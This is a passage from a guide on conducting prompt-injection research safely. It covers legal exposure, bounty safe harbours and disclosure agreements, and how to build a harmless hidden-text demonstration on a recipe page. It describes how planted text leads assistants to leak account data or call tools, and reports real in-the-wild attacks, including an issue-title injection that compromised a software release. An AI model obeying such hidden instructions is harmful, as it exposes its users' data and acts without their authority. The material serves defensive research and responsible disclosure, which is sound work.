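It is unclear how the rule on other people's accounts applies to prompt injection. A stranger's assistant might read the recipe page and send a value from the stranger's account to the researcher's server. The researcher would not have logged in to anything, and the assistant would have had its user's permission to read the account, but she would still have obtained a stranger's data by a method she designed. The Department's policy dates from sixteen days after Preamble first emailed OpenAI about prompt injection, and its examples include embellished dating profiles and employees checking sports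 scores at work. Prosecutors would have to prove that she knowingly accessed something she was not allowed to. That would be difficult if one visitor had strayed onto an obscure page, but easier if she had put the text where she knew strangers' assistants would read it.

The policy may not protect all research on AI. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the Department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the Department for guidance on AI systems, but none had come by January 2026. The uncertainty matters more for someone studying biased output than for the recipe-page researcher, because hidden text that steals account data is a security flaw on any ordinary reading. A finding that meets the vendors' outcome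 test should therefore meet the Department's definition too.

But the policy only guides federal prosecutors, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that it has no effect on civil claims under the same Act, so a company can still sue. Prosecutors in other countries apply their own laws.

### The refused copyright exemption

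Copyright law is a less obvious risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Software can be such a work, so researchers feared that getting past an AI system's safeguards might break this law even if they copied nothing. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. In the 2024 round, supporters asked for an exemption for research into harmful or undesirable output from generative AI. The Librarian refused it in a final rule published on 28 October (Federal Register, 2024).

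The refusal was better for researchers than it sounds, because the Register concluded in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that the law probably did not apply to this research. Someone who logs in with a valid password and then breaks the terms of service has not circumvented the login, and most district courts that have considered the question agree. Breaking into the login system itself would be different. The model's guardrails do not control access to a work, because they let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts. As far as the Register could tell, the model processes a jailbreak prompt the same way as any other.

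The hidden lines on the recipe page are also text that a model processes in the ordinary way, so the same reasoning should protect the researcher, though this is not guaranteed. The Register called the record thin, and she considered jailbreak prompts, not text planted for an assistant to find. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Register must consult, agreed that the law would not apply to most of the research but thought it might cover certain prompts, and it supported an exemption.

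An older exemption for security research is still in force, but it requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner or operator. It adds little for someone testing a vendor's online assistant, who needs the vendor's permission anyway. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for medical device repair. The first comments on new proposals are due on 7 December 2026, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

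The Register also found that the main obstacle to this research was the companies' control of their own platforms. Researchers had described companies suspending their accounts and banning their email addresses, IP addresses and credit cards. A copyright exemption would not prevent a vendor from taking these measures.

### What a safe harbour covers

A safe harbour can protect researchers from the civil claims that the Justice Department's policy leaves open, because it is a promise from the company most likely to sue. HackerOne offers its customers two standard versions. The Gold Standard Safe Harbor, introduced in 2022, covers research on conventional systems such as web applications. The Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor followed on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to grant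 limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

A company can adopt one safe harbour without the other. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes get the Gold Standard version by default but have to opt in to the AI version, and a badge on the programme's page shows that a company has adopted a safe harbour. Prompt injection could come under either. The browser assistant is software that leaks data, which sounds like the older Gold Standard version, but the researcher makes it leak by probing how a model behaves, which the newer AI version describes. If she finds only the Gold Standard, she should write to the vendor before testing, as HackerOne advises for any borderline conduct.

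HackerOne says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that it may not withdraw a safe harbour retroactively. Other companies write their own terms. IBM's terms (2025) define good-faith research almost as the Justice Department does, but also require that testing be designed to avoid harm to IBM. A researcher might reasonably wonder whether an embarrassing publication counts as harm.

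A company that promises not to sue a researcher may still terminate her account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* therefore proposes that companies commit to both a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account termination. HackerOne's announcement does not mention account termination, which its "limited exemptions" from terms of service may or may not cover. In February 2025, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. HackerOne's framework has since improved protection, but only at companies that adopt it.

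A vendor cannot waive another party's rights. HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and GitHub tells researchers that it cannot authorise research on behalf of other entities or protect researchers from third parties' legal action. However, before GitHub passes details of a report to an affected third party, it obtains that party's commitment not to take legal action against the researcher. It shares the researcher's name only with her written permission.

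Testing an agent involves third parties more often than testing ordinary software does, because an agent is useful largely for the outside tools and data it can reach. OpenAI requires any testing of risks from MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside tools and data) to comply with any third party's terms of service. If the researcher connects her assistant to another company's calendar, she has to read that company's terms as well.

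Safe harbours also tend to exclude taking data, which is a problem when the best proof of an injection is that data left the account. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's disclosure policy in January 2026 allowed only the minimum actions needed to prove a vulnerability and told researchers to avoid harm such as exfiltrating or deleting data. IBM does not authorise testing that compromises or exfiltrates data. The recipe page arguably breaks such a rule, taken literally. The researcher has a good defence if the only thing that leaves is a random value she put in her own test account, and she can ask the vendor to confirm in writing that this is allowed.

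If the leaked data belongs to someone else, the vendor's permission does not replace that person's consent. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach, and suggests that a written authorisation may help a company distinguish research from a breach. Such an authorisation helps the company more than it helps a researcher whose log contains a stranger's email address.

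### Confidentiality clauses

Researchers who join a bounty programme can lose the right to publish their findings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes this problem for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for these jailbreaks and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without its express consent. Neither agreement clearly lets a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

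Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking, is much more open. It covers the Claude Fable 5 model and pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. Researchers may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the cyber programme after the US government reportedly got access to the model suspended within days of its launch. They may be right, but the two kinds of jailbreak also pose different risks. Instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous after the developer fixes the jailbreak that produced them, whereas defenders can often patch the software that a cyberattack exploits.

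Vendors have a reasonable case for some confidentiality. If a researcher publishes an attack before it is fixed, other people can use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that non-disclosure agreements address this risk. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish in its disclosure policy and asked them only to coordinate the timing to prevent harm to customers and others. A vendor could go further and argue that even old attacks are worth keeping private, because a fix for one wording may not stop the next.

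This last argument is stronger for prompt injection than for ordinary flaws, since anyone can reword a payload. But it would also justify permanent silence about every prompt injection, because none has a complete fix. Silence also does more harm than it does with a jailbreak, because users of a hijacked assistant may be able to protect themselves if they know about the problem, for instance by disconnecting their email.

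A researcher who finds a prompt-injection vulnerability normally has to notify each affected company herself, but a broad agreement with one vendor may forbid her to warn the others. Almost the same restriction applies to jailbreaks.

The article's other complaints apply less well to the recipe-page researcher. Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The recipe-page researcher probably has somewhere to send her report, because disclosure programmes that exclude jailbreaks usually accept reports of data theft. Her demonstration also reveals nothing comparable to a weapon recipe, so the best reason for keeping a finding secret after a fix does not apply. But if her hidden text changes only the summary, her position is much like that of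 someone reporting a jailbreak, and the vendor's safe harbour may not clearly cover her.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement that would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers notify governments and other affected vendors and, after a fix or an agreed period, describe their work at a high level. This would suit prompt injection well. The agreed period would be particularly useful because researchers could publish without first settling whether the vendor had really fixed the flaw. The clauses in current agreements are restrictive enough to worry about, but the article does not show how many researchers they deter, because its evidence of damage is mostly the wording of the clauses, the authors' own experience and critical comments online.

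The researcher should look for such a clause before submitting anything, because the agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe cover every finding sent through the programme. She needs to know how long the duty lasts, whether it covers the flaw's existence or only the details, and whether she may tell other vendors. If the terms are too strict, she can give up the bounty and take the report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

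### The recipe page on her own site and on a forum

In the simplest test, the researcher uses her own page, her own server and her own account, which contains only data she invented. If the assistant's vendor has a safe harbour, it can cover what she does to the assistant. If she rents space for the page, she should also check the hosting company's terms, which may restrict malicious content. The main remaining risk is that someone else happens to visit the page with an assistant from another company, which has not offered her safe harbour.

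She might prefer to post the recipe on a busy cooking forum, since a real attacker probably would. The forum's owner has not agreed to the test, and the assistant's vendor cannot agree on the owner's behalf. If the forum's terms forbid hidden or deceptive text, the owner can delete the post and ban her, and may have a claim for breach of contract. Under the Justice Department's policy, breaking those terms would not by itself lead to a federal charge, but the policy would protect her less than it did on her own site. If she leaves a working payload where strangers' assistants will read it, she will find it hard to argue that she designed the test to avoid harming individuals.

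The forum's owner can give written permission for the post but cannot consent to the loss of data from members' email accounts. To show that the attack works through a forum post, the researcher can install forum software on her own server, restrict access to it, and post the recipe from one test account while signed in to the assistant with another.

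## Building a demonstration that harms no one

Even with the vendor's permission, the researcher could receive a stranger's data on her server or change something in an account she does not own. She can prevent most of this by building the page so that, if the attack works on the wrong person, it can collect little data and cannot send it anywhere.

The usual rules for testing software are a good starting point. Under the *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template* from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, a researcher may exploit a flaw only as far as she needs to confirm it. She may not use it to take data, and she must stop if she comes across sensitive information. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* has much the same rule. In July 2026 CISA and four other agencies, from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK, advised vendors to put such a limit in their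 policies, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*. In an example from Microsoft, a researcher could prove that SQL injection gave her administrator access to a database, but she could not use that access to run commands on the server.

Prompt injection is harder to confirm this way because a database can accurately report what access someone has, while an assistant's output may falsely indicate that it can send email or has already done so. Microsoft excludes reports in which a model only appeared to run code. The researcher therefore still has to observe a random value leaving her test account.

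### The account and its contents

Google tells researchers to target only their own accounts. It also recommends a dedicated test account, because it cannot promise to restore an account it disables because of testing. In an early-2026 bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft asked participants to include the string "MSOBB" in their account names where possible, so its staff could recognise security research.

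The demonstration account should be nearly empty. A researcher who uses her own mailbox exposes everyone who has written to her, none of whom agreed to take part. She should connect only the services the test needs and use a separate browser profile, since a browser assistant may be able to act on any site where she is signed in.

Random strings are safer than realistic data. An invented phone number or email address may belong to someone, and a plausible card number could set off a fraud alert. Using a new string for each trial also lets the researcher match every line in the log to one attempt.

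She can store the string in a note with an odd name, such as "lentil test note", and request only that note in the hidden text. If a stranger's assistant obeys the text, it should find no such note. Models do not follow instructions exactly, so an assistant might send something similar, but requesting one note is still far safer than requesting whatever the account contains.

### How much to prove

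A demonstration can have the assistant output a marker, which shows that it obeyed the hidden text. It can also have the assistant use a tool to do something harmless, such as creating a note, or send an invented value out of the account. Each of these proves more than the last, and the researcher should go only as far as her claim requires.

A marker is enough for a private first test, but it rarely satisfies a vendor. The main exception is an attack whose harm is in the output itself, such as Måløy's halved financial figures. A researcher only needs to make a marker appear in place of a figure to show that hidden text in one document can corrupt a report drawn from another.

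A marker phrase can also appear in the output when the injection has failed. For example, an assistant may warn the user that the page contains hidden text asking for "purple lentil seven". Searching the output for it would count that warning as a successful attack, so someone has to read the sentence around the phrase.

To show that an attacker can make the assistant act without authority, a researcher needs only a harmless tool call, as long as it uses the same tool and passes the same confirmation step as the harmful one. If the assistant asks the user before deleting a note but not before creating one, creating a note doesn't show that an attacker could delete one. She would do better to delete a note she wrote for the test. OpenAI asks for a harmful action or a leak, so she should explain in her report what damage the same permission would allow.

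To support a claim that an attacker can steal data, a researcher only has to show one invented value, taken from one place, leaving the account. This step comes last because it carries the most risk, although vendors don't always consider theft the worst outcome. Google pays its highest AI reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data, so a researcher who has shown such a change doesn't need to demonstrate theft as well.

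A researcher can follow Google's general rules by demonstrating one real consequence of a vulnerability and leaving its full extent to Google's staff, who can see the code. Google judges impact by what the report demonstrates, and it discourages `alert(1)`, the customary harmless pop-up that proves an attacker's script can run on someone else's website. But it also asks researchers to report a potential problem as soon as they find it. Its panel then works out the maximum impact itself, and routinely pays more for good reports when the researcher missed the consequences or could not fully analyse them.

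Microsoft is stricter and prohibits any use of a flaw beyond the initial proof of concept, including running additional code or listing internal files. After one invented value has left the account, taking more would add a good deal of risk and very little evidence. If a vendor still disputes, for example, that the same route reaches email, she can offer to put an invented message in the test mailbox and repeat the trial.

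### Where the value goes

The safest place for a demonstration payload to send data is a domain that does not exist, such as one ending in ".invalid". Under the rules in *Special-Use Domain Names* (Cheshire and Krochmal, 2013), looking up such a name always fails, and no registry may sell one. The domain example.com, which people often use as a harmless placeholder, works normally and leads to a real web server run by IANA, the body that looks after the internet's names and numbers, so a payload that sends data there delivers it to somebody else's machine.

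When an assistant tries to open an address under example.invalid, the attempt fails before it connects to anything, so whatever follows the domain name in the address is not sent. The domain name itself might still reach a name server, because the standard only recommends that software stop the query early. The test value should therefore not be part of the domain name.

The drawback is that nothing arrives, so the researcher has to find her evidence at the sending end. If the assistant works inside her own browser, the browser's network record will show the failed request. If the vendor's servers open pages on the assistant's behalf, she may see nothing and will need a server of her own. Chhabria, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents*, describes a test system by the company Promptfoo that uses such a server to record requests, so it doesn't need a second model to judge whether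 the attack worked. Promptfoo counts any request to the server as a failure by the agent. That criterion is too loose for a vulnerability report, because a request alone does not show that any data left.

Her server can compare each incoming value with the ones she has issued, record the trial number and time if they match, and discard the rest. Web servers commonly log every visitor's IP address and the full URL requested, so she has to turn that logging off and check whether her hosting company keeps its own copy. The server should reply with an empty page, since anything else gives the agent more text to read.

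### Who can open the page, and until when

If the assistant reads pages through the researcher's signed-in browser, she can put the recipe behind a password. If the vendor's servers fetch the page instead, a password may not work, but she can use a long random address that she gives only to the vendor and doesn't link to from any other page. This protects the page less well than a password, because addresses leak through chat messages, link previews and browser histories. She can also have her server add the hidden lines only when a request includes a test code, and send everyone else an ordinary recipe.

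She should choose a removal date before the page goes up. The vendor can reproduce the attack from a copy of the file on its own systems, so the page does not need to stay online for the whole embargo.

Search engines and archives may keep copies of a demonstration after the researcher deletes it, and those copies still contain the payload. If she lets her domain name lapse, a stranger could register it and receive any data the old copies send there. She can prevent this by keeping the name or using example.invalid, which nobody can register.

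### Canary Commons

HOL's *Canary Commons* applies many of these choices in a public collection of 100 test cases, all of which have passed a safety review. Each case is a short text for a tester to plant in material that an agent will read. The collection has 25 cases for software documentation, 20 for proposed code changes and bug reports, 20 for MCP tools, 15 for agents' add-on skills, 10 for installation instructions, and 10 for an agent's memory or workspace files.

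The cases contain no real credentials, destructive commands or working destinations. Each case has its own numbered marker, such as CANARY_004, so testers can tell which case produced a marker they see. The planted instruction is to return the marker in 51 cases, to create it with a tool in 16, and to send it to example.invalid in 17. These three actions match the three steps on the ladder.

The remaining 16 cases contain an instruction to store the marker in the agent's long-term memory, so that later sessions repeat it. This harmlessly tests for an attack that persists after the agent leaves the page, but the tester has to clear the memory afterwards or it will contaminate the next trial.

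HOL also states the safe behaviour it expects in each case. If the planted text contains an instruction to return a marker, the agent should ignore it, continue with the user's task and not output the marker in response to that text. This wording still allows the agent to mention the marker in a warning. The recipe-page researcher could similarly write that the assistant should return the ingredients and the method and open no other address. Microsoft's Copilot bounty also required reports to describe how the researcher would expect the system to behave.

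The collection tests resistance to prompt injection less thoroughly than its size suggests, because its 100 cases contain only six different instructions. Cases that share an instruction differ only in marker, location and formatting, so an agent could pass by learning to ignore six sentences. HOL holds out every fifth case from training, presumably so that developers can test on text their models have not seen, but the held-out cases repeat the wording of the others, and all 100 are on the public page. HOL says that the collection does not prove a system secure. The collection is most useful as a pattern for writing safe payloads.

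### What the antivirus test file can and cannot teach

Antivirus companies faced a similar problem decades ago. Their customers wanted to check that the software was working, and the obvious way was to give it a virus. *Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research (EICAR), compares this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR worked with another research group to produce a harmless substitute, a 68-byte file made up entirely of typeable characters. By agreement, antivirus products treat it as a virus, but running it only prints a message identifying it as a test file.

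Before that agreement, most vendors had their own test files, which other vendors' products did not detect. One shared file let a customer test any product in the same way. EICAR also supplies the file in a zip archive and in a zip within a zip, to show how many layers a scanner checks. Grooten (2018) wrote in *Throwback Thursday* that Virus Bulletin's test lab still scanned the file as one of the first steps in setting up a product.

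A shared test phrase for prompt injection would have some of the same uses as the EICAR test file. A security team could use it to check that a detector was switched on. The team could also place the phrase in a comment, in metadata and in invisible text to find out which of these the detector inspects, much as EICAR's archived copies of its file test whether a scanner looks inside archives.

The phrase would be weak evidence of whether a model obeys new instructions. A scanner only has to recognise the 68 bytes, so detecting them proves that it is running but not that it can catch a new virus. A vendor could likewise train a model to ignore one famous sentence, and the model could still obey instructions worded differently. In Promptfoo's tests, according to Chhabria, the hiding places that worked varied by model, and instructions disguised as ordinary advice succeeded most often. Chhabria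 gives no success rates and the models named are old, but the variation is what one would expect if models respond partly to style.

Another difference is that a working scanner raises an alarm at the test file, whereas a working assistant does nothing unusual. If the marker doesn't appear, the assistant may have resisted the instruction or may never have received it. To find out which, the researcher can hide a harmless fact in the same way, such as that the soup serves seven, and ask the assistant how many it serves. If the assistant answers seven, the hidden text is reaching the model.

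Even a harmless string can cause trouble if enough systems react to it. Grooten mentions proof-of-concept attacks that put the EICAR string into a blockchain, a ledger that many computers store, to disrupt service. If AI systems blocked any page containing an agreed injection phrase, someone could plant the phrase on a competitor's website to get it blocked.

### Strangers' agents and crawlers

Bots will probably find a public page before people do. Rowe's *Retail opportunity and threat* reports that automated traffic overtook human traffic in 2024, reaching 51% of the total. Most of these bots pose no problem, because an ordinary crawler copies the recipe without following any instructions. But an AI agent that reads the page may follow the hidden text, even though no person chose to visit.

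Security tools are among the systems more likely to be harmed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes agents that probe servers for weaknesses and follow instructions in the servers' replies, which can let an attacker run commands on the tester's own systems. A company that used such a tool to inspect unfamiliar websites could be harmed by the lentil soup demonstration without being its target.

Places that agents read automatically are even worse for test payloads. GitHub Next's *Canary* describes a real attack that began with hostile text in the title of a GitHub issue, a public bug report. An AI system that sorted incoming issues read the title, which led to a compromised release of the coding tool Cline that installed a separate AI agent on developers' machines. A researcher who leaves a test payload in a public issue tracker exposes it to the same kind of system, so she should use a private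 copy of the project instead. A notice to AI agents, like the one that opens Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, may also help, but it should not be the only protection.

If a bystander's assistant does send something, the researcher is holding a stranger's data. Microsoft tells anyone who accidentally reaches such data to stop at once, notify the company, delete the data and mention it in the report, without sharing what it was. If another company's assistant sent the data, she should tell that company too. The Department of Justice suggests rules organisations can set for these situations, such as letting researchers view sensitive information only as far as needed to identify the flaw and forbidding them to keep it.

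Configuring the server to discard unexpected values satisfies such a rule automatically, but also destroys the evidence of who was affected. A reasonable compromise is to keep the time of the visit and the assistant's name, if the request includes one. The assistant's vendor may then be able to find the session in its records, and the researcher never stores the private value.

### Stating the limits of a test

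A researcher who has taken these precautions should say so. In July 2026 Rein Security described a five-step attack on a major retailer's AI shopping assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Rein worked from an emulator, stayed within its own session, modified nothing and did not try to overload the service (denial-of-service testing). The retailer has to decide whether customers were affected, and it can check this account against its own logs.

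Rein also says it ran code on the retailer's live backend, the servers behind the assistant. This is hard to reconcile with its claim to have stayed in its own session, because those servers presumably also handled other shoppers. Both claims could be true if the code only read harmless information about the machine. A fuller statement would name the commands, the data they could have reached and the point at which Rein stopped. Under rules like Microsoft's, the researchers should have stopped and reported the vulnerability as soon as they had shown that code would run.

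F-Secure, another security company, avoided the problem by building everything itself. For *Can AI shopping agents be trusted?*, a researcher created an imitation online marketplace and told a shopping agent to find and buy the best spring coat. One product review offered a discount at another address, which led to a page that collected data. The results varied between runs. No retailer or customer was at risk, but a test like this cannot show that a particular retailer's assistant has the flaw. The recipe page falls between the two approaches, since the assistant is the real product but the page, the account and the data belong to the researcher.

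### Signs that a demonstration has gone wrong

If the demonstration collects a value that the researcher never issued, that value is real data. It may have come from a stranger, or from her own account if she forgot to disconnect something. She should take the page offline before investigating, because every further visit could expose more real data.

Visits from unknown agents appear when she was not running a trial, often from networks she does not use. A request for the recipe alone probably came from a crawler. If a request to her data-collecting address follows, she needs to check whether the value has been filled in. If it has, an agent has probably obeyed the hidden text. A blank value may mean nothing, because some crawlers open every address they find in a page's source.

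If the marker appears in a new conversation while the recipe page is closed, that suggests the assistant has stored the instruction in its memory. The researcher should discard the trials that followed and start again with a fresh account.

The easiest failure to overlook is a payload that stays live after publication. An article about the attack sends readers to the page, and some will ask an assistant to summarise it. On the removal date, she should open the address while signed out and check the page's source, because the page looks like an innocent recipe even with the hidden text still in it. If readers need something to look at, she can replace the page with a screenshot of the recipe and a description of what the hidden text did.

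## Labelling hidden content on a proof-of-concept page

Without a label, someone who checks the recipe page's source will find a few lines written for an AI assistant but can't tell whether a researcher or an attacker put them there. A harmless payload limits what can go wrong, but whoever finds it still has to guess its purpose.

### How people mistake tests for attacks

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for indirect prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose monthly snapshots each hold 2 to 3 billion pages. When its staff searched for typical phrases, such as "if you are an AI", most of what they found was harmless text about prompt injection, including research papers, educational posts and security articles. So they matched patterns first, then had Google's Gemini model judge what each suspicious passage was for and whether it fitted the surrounding document,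 and finally reviewed the results by hand.

Google's categories still mixed tests with attacks. Its example of malicious data theft is what it describes as "a website author performing an experiment". Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it does not give the number of pages or estimate how many belonged to people running tests, so the figure is weak evidence about criminals.

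Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran into the same problem in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases, and added results from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. Of 31,206 matches, they confirmed 15,387 as instructions meant for AI systems. The rest included tutorials, documentation and news articles. About 87% of the confirmed instructions were invisible to visitors.

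The researchers sorted the confirmed instructions by apparent purpose into six categories, none of which is security research. A marker test would probably be counted among the 2,499 instructions that site owners use to catch bots, typically by asking any AI to include a certain word in its response. A security researcher's request for "purple lentil seven" has the same form, so nobody could tell the two apart without information from outside the sentence.

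*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test in which the owner of a personal website added white, one-pixel text to its pages on 12 April, asking AI agents to visit an address and give their names. The test ended after eleven days because an unknown third party had reported the text to the hosting company as a policy violation. The text did no harm beyond logging the visits, but the write-up mentions no notice to visitors. A label with contact details would have let the complainant write to the owner first, though it might not have saved the experiment, since the host may forbid hidden instructions whatever their purpose.

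Search engines may also penalise the site. In its Bing guidelines, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, Microsoft warns that a site attempting prompt injection on Bing's language models may drop in or disappear from search results. The quoted rule makes no exception for research.

### Why a reader cannot assume it is a test

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has collected hidden instructions from malicious sites. In December 2025 it reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The attackers claimed in the hidden text that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. In the page's code, they had numbered the attempts and noted the hiding technique for each, much as a researcher would in a test suite. Unit 42 knew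 of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

Unit 42 publishes a list of the sites it found as indicators of compromise. Security teams commonly load such indicators into their blocking tools. The list includes the scam page and a personal blog whose hidden text asks AI systems to repeat the word "cabbage" millions of times. Unit 42 rates the blog's joke as low severity in its article, but the list has no ratings. A researcher who leaves an unexplained payload online risks having the site added to that list.

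Criminals also run tests. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a payload, found by the security company Forcepoint, that appeared to be a widely distributed test, perhaps meant to identify vulnerable AI systems before sending anything worse. Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, reported two active campaigns in July, one of which used a site resembling ordinary documentation for a fake programming library. Telling a worried reader that hidden text is "only a test" therefore gives little reassurance unless the reader can find out whose test it is.

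### The nearest thing to a standard

No published standard appears to cover labels for prompt-injection demonstrations. The closest model comes from people who measure the internet by sending other people's machines unsolicited packets, called probes, which can set off alarms. In *Attribution of Internet Probes*, Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman (2023) suggest that the sender publish a short text file at a fixed address on their site, with a contact, an expiry date, preferred languages and a one-line description. Each probe can also include a link to the file. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published the document for information only, so nobody has to follow it.

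Several newer proposals deal with neighbouring problems:

- Fane (2026), in *The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration*, proposes a file in which a site declares whether its content is safe for AI agents and hardened against prompt injection. This is one person's draft, due to expire on 7 January 2027, and a declaration for a whole domain is too coarse for a single test page.
- Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends a setting called `untrustedContentHint`, with which a website can mark the data its tools return to an agent as untrusted. It applies to the output of tools and does not cover the text of a page.
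- Search Engine Journal describes ways to mark AI-generated content, using an attribute on one section of a page, a tag for the whole page or an HTTP header, which is information a server sends along with a page. These identify text that an AI wrote, when the recipe page needs to identify text written for one. A section-level attribute would be the right shape, because it could attach to the exact lines.

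Site owners have also begun to invent their own headers. Khodayari and colleagues found 6,535 instructions in one named X-AI and another 1,022 in one named X-LLM. These headers are a poor place for a researcher's label because they mostly carry the instructions themselves. Khodayari and colleagues counted every phrase they matched in a header as a real injection, without inspecting it further, so they would have counted a label that quoted its payload in an X-AI header.

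### What a label should contain

Without a standard, the researcher can work from what a stranger would want to know on finding the hidden lines.

- The page contains hidden text addressed to AI systems. This goes first, because a visitor who is using an assistant should stop before reading anything else.
- Who placed the text, and how to reach them. Vyncke and colleagues consider the contact the most important part of a probe's description. They recommend a shared address over a personal one, since anybody can read it.
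- Why the text is there. "Security research" is too vague to be useful. If the label describes a test of whether a browser assistant sends account data to a website, a reader can compare that with what the hidden text requests.
- Where the text is and how she hid it, in enough detail for a person to find it without reading code.
- The exact words, or a plain description of them during an embargo. Leaving the words out of the label keeps few secrets, because anyone who can open the page can read its source. A researcher who needs secrecy has to restrict access to the page.
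- What happens if an AI system obeys, including what its user would see. The user may see nothing unusual, and should know that.
- What data the researcher records. This includes any logs her hosting company keeps, which visitors are unlikely to think of.
- Which product she is testing and whether she has reported the problem. During an embargo she can leave out the name and say only that the vendor knows.
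- When she placed the text and when she will remove it. If the removal date has passed, the finder knows that somebody has forgotten the page.

Forgotten pages are common. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of pages where they had found injections, and about 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained one. Site owners who want to keep bots away may mean to leave an injection up that long, but a researcher with an embargo does not.

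Few visitors will read all nine items, so she can put the warning, the contact and the purpose in two or three sentences at the top and list the rest below.

### Where each reader will look

Most people will only see the rendered page, so the main notice belongs above the recipe as ordinary text. If it were at the bottom, or behind a link marked "about this site", people would see it after their assistant had already read the whole page.

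For analysts and programmers who look at the source, the researcher can add a short comment directly before the hidden lines. The comment is kept if somebody copies the source into a bug report. If somebody selects the recipe on screen and pastes it into a document, the comment is lost, but the hidden lines may well be copied, as they were when Copilot copied Måløy's hidden instructions into new Word files. To cover that case, the label has to be part of the hidden text, in the same element as the payload and next to it.

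A label in an HTML comment does little for AI systems. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions they had found, giving them each page in four formats. The models followed 3.9% of the instructions when software had reduced the page to plain text, 1.1% when they received the HTML, and 0.2% when they received the complete response with its headers. Some of the difference is an artefact, because the longer formats exceeded some models' input limits and caused errors in 20% to 26% of trials. The researchers attribute the rest to the loss of clues that a passage was hidden when the page is converted to plain text. The conversion also removes comments and headers, so models given plain text, which were the most likely to obey the payload, would never receive a label placed in either.

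A machine-readable notice, such as a tag in the page's metadata or a file like the one for probes, is still easy to add. Few programs will look for it, since nobody has agreed on a name, but it may help a crawler's operators investigate a strange request. The researcher should word it as a description, not an order. Text that orders a model to show a warning is itself a prompt injection, even if the motive is good, and a well-defended model ought to resist it. *Battling Shadow AI* (van Doorn, 2025) describes a test of such orders. Van Doorn's company, Eye Security, added text to its documents telling AI tools to warn users about sharing company data. Most of the models he tested displayed a carefully worded warning, but results varied between tools, and some models flagged the text as suspicious and ignored it. Tools that read documents as images missed the text if it was invisible.

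Unit 42 uses both styles in its own article, which quotes many attacks. The article opens with a visible note advising people not to give the page to an AI agent, followed by a directive for agents to treat the content as educational and not to follow the commands or certain links. An agent that obeys this directive may also obey a hostile one further down the page.

The researcher should also keep the page out of search results. They can use a `noindex` tag to request that search engines not list it, or a robots.txt file to request that crawlers not fetch it. Using both can be counterproductive, because a crawler that follows robots.txt never reads the tag, and the search engine may still list the bare address if another site links to it. Crawlers can also ignore these requests. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* mentions an earlier test in which nine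 of twelve AI crawlers ignored robots.txt. A password is more reliable, provided the assistant can still access the page.

### Readers who hear the page

Text in the background colour is invisible to people looking at the screen, but a screen reader will usually read it out along with everything else. University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* makes this point about teachers who hide text in assignments to catch students using AI. The hidden text also catches disabled students, and teachers can't tell the two groups apart. Watkins, in *Deceptive Assessment Has No Place in Education*, objects to the practice partly for the same reason.

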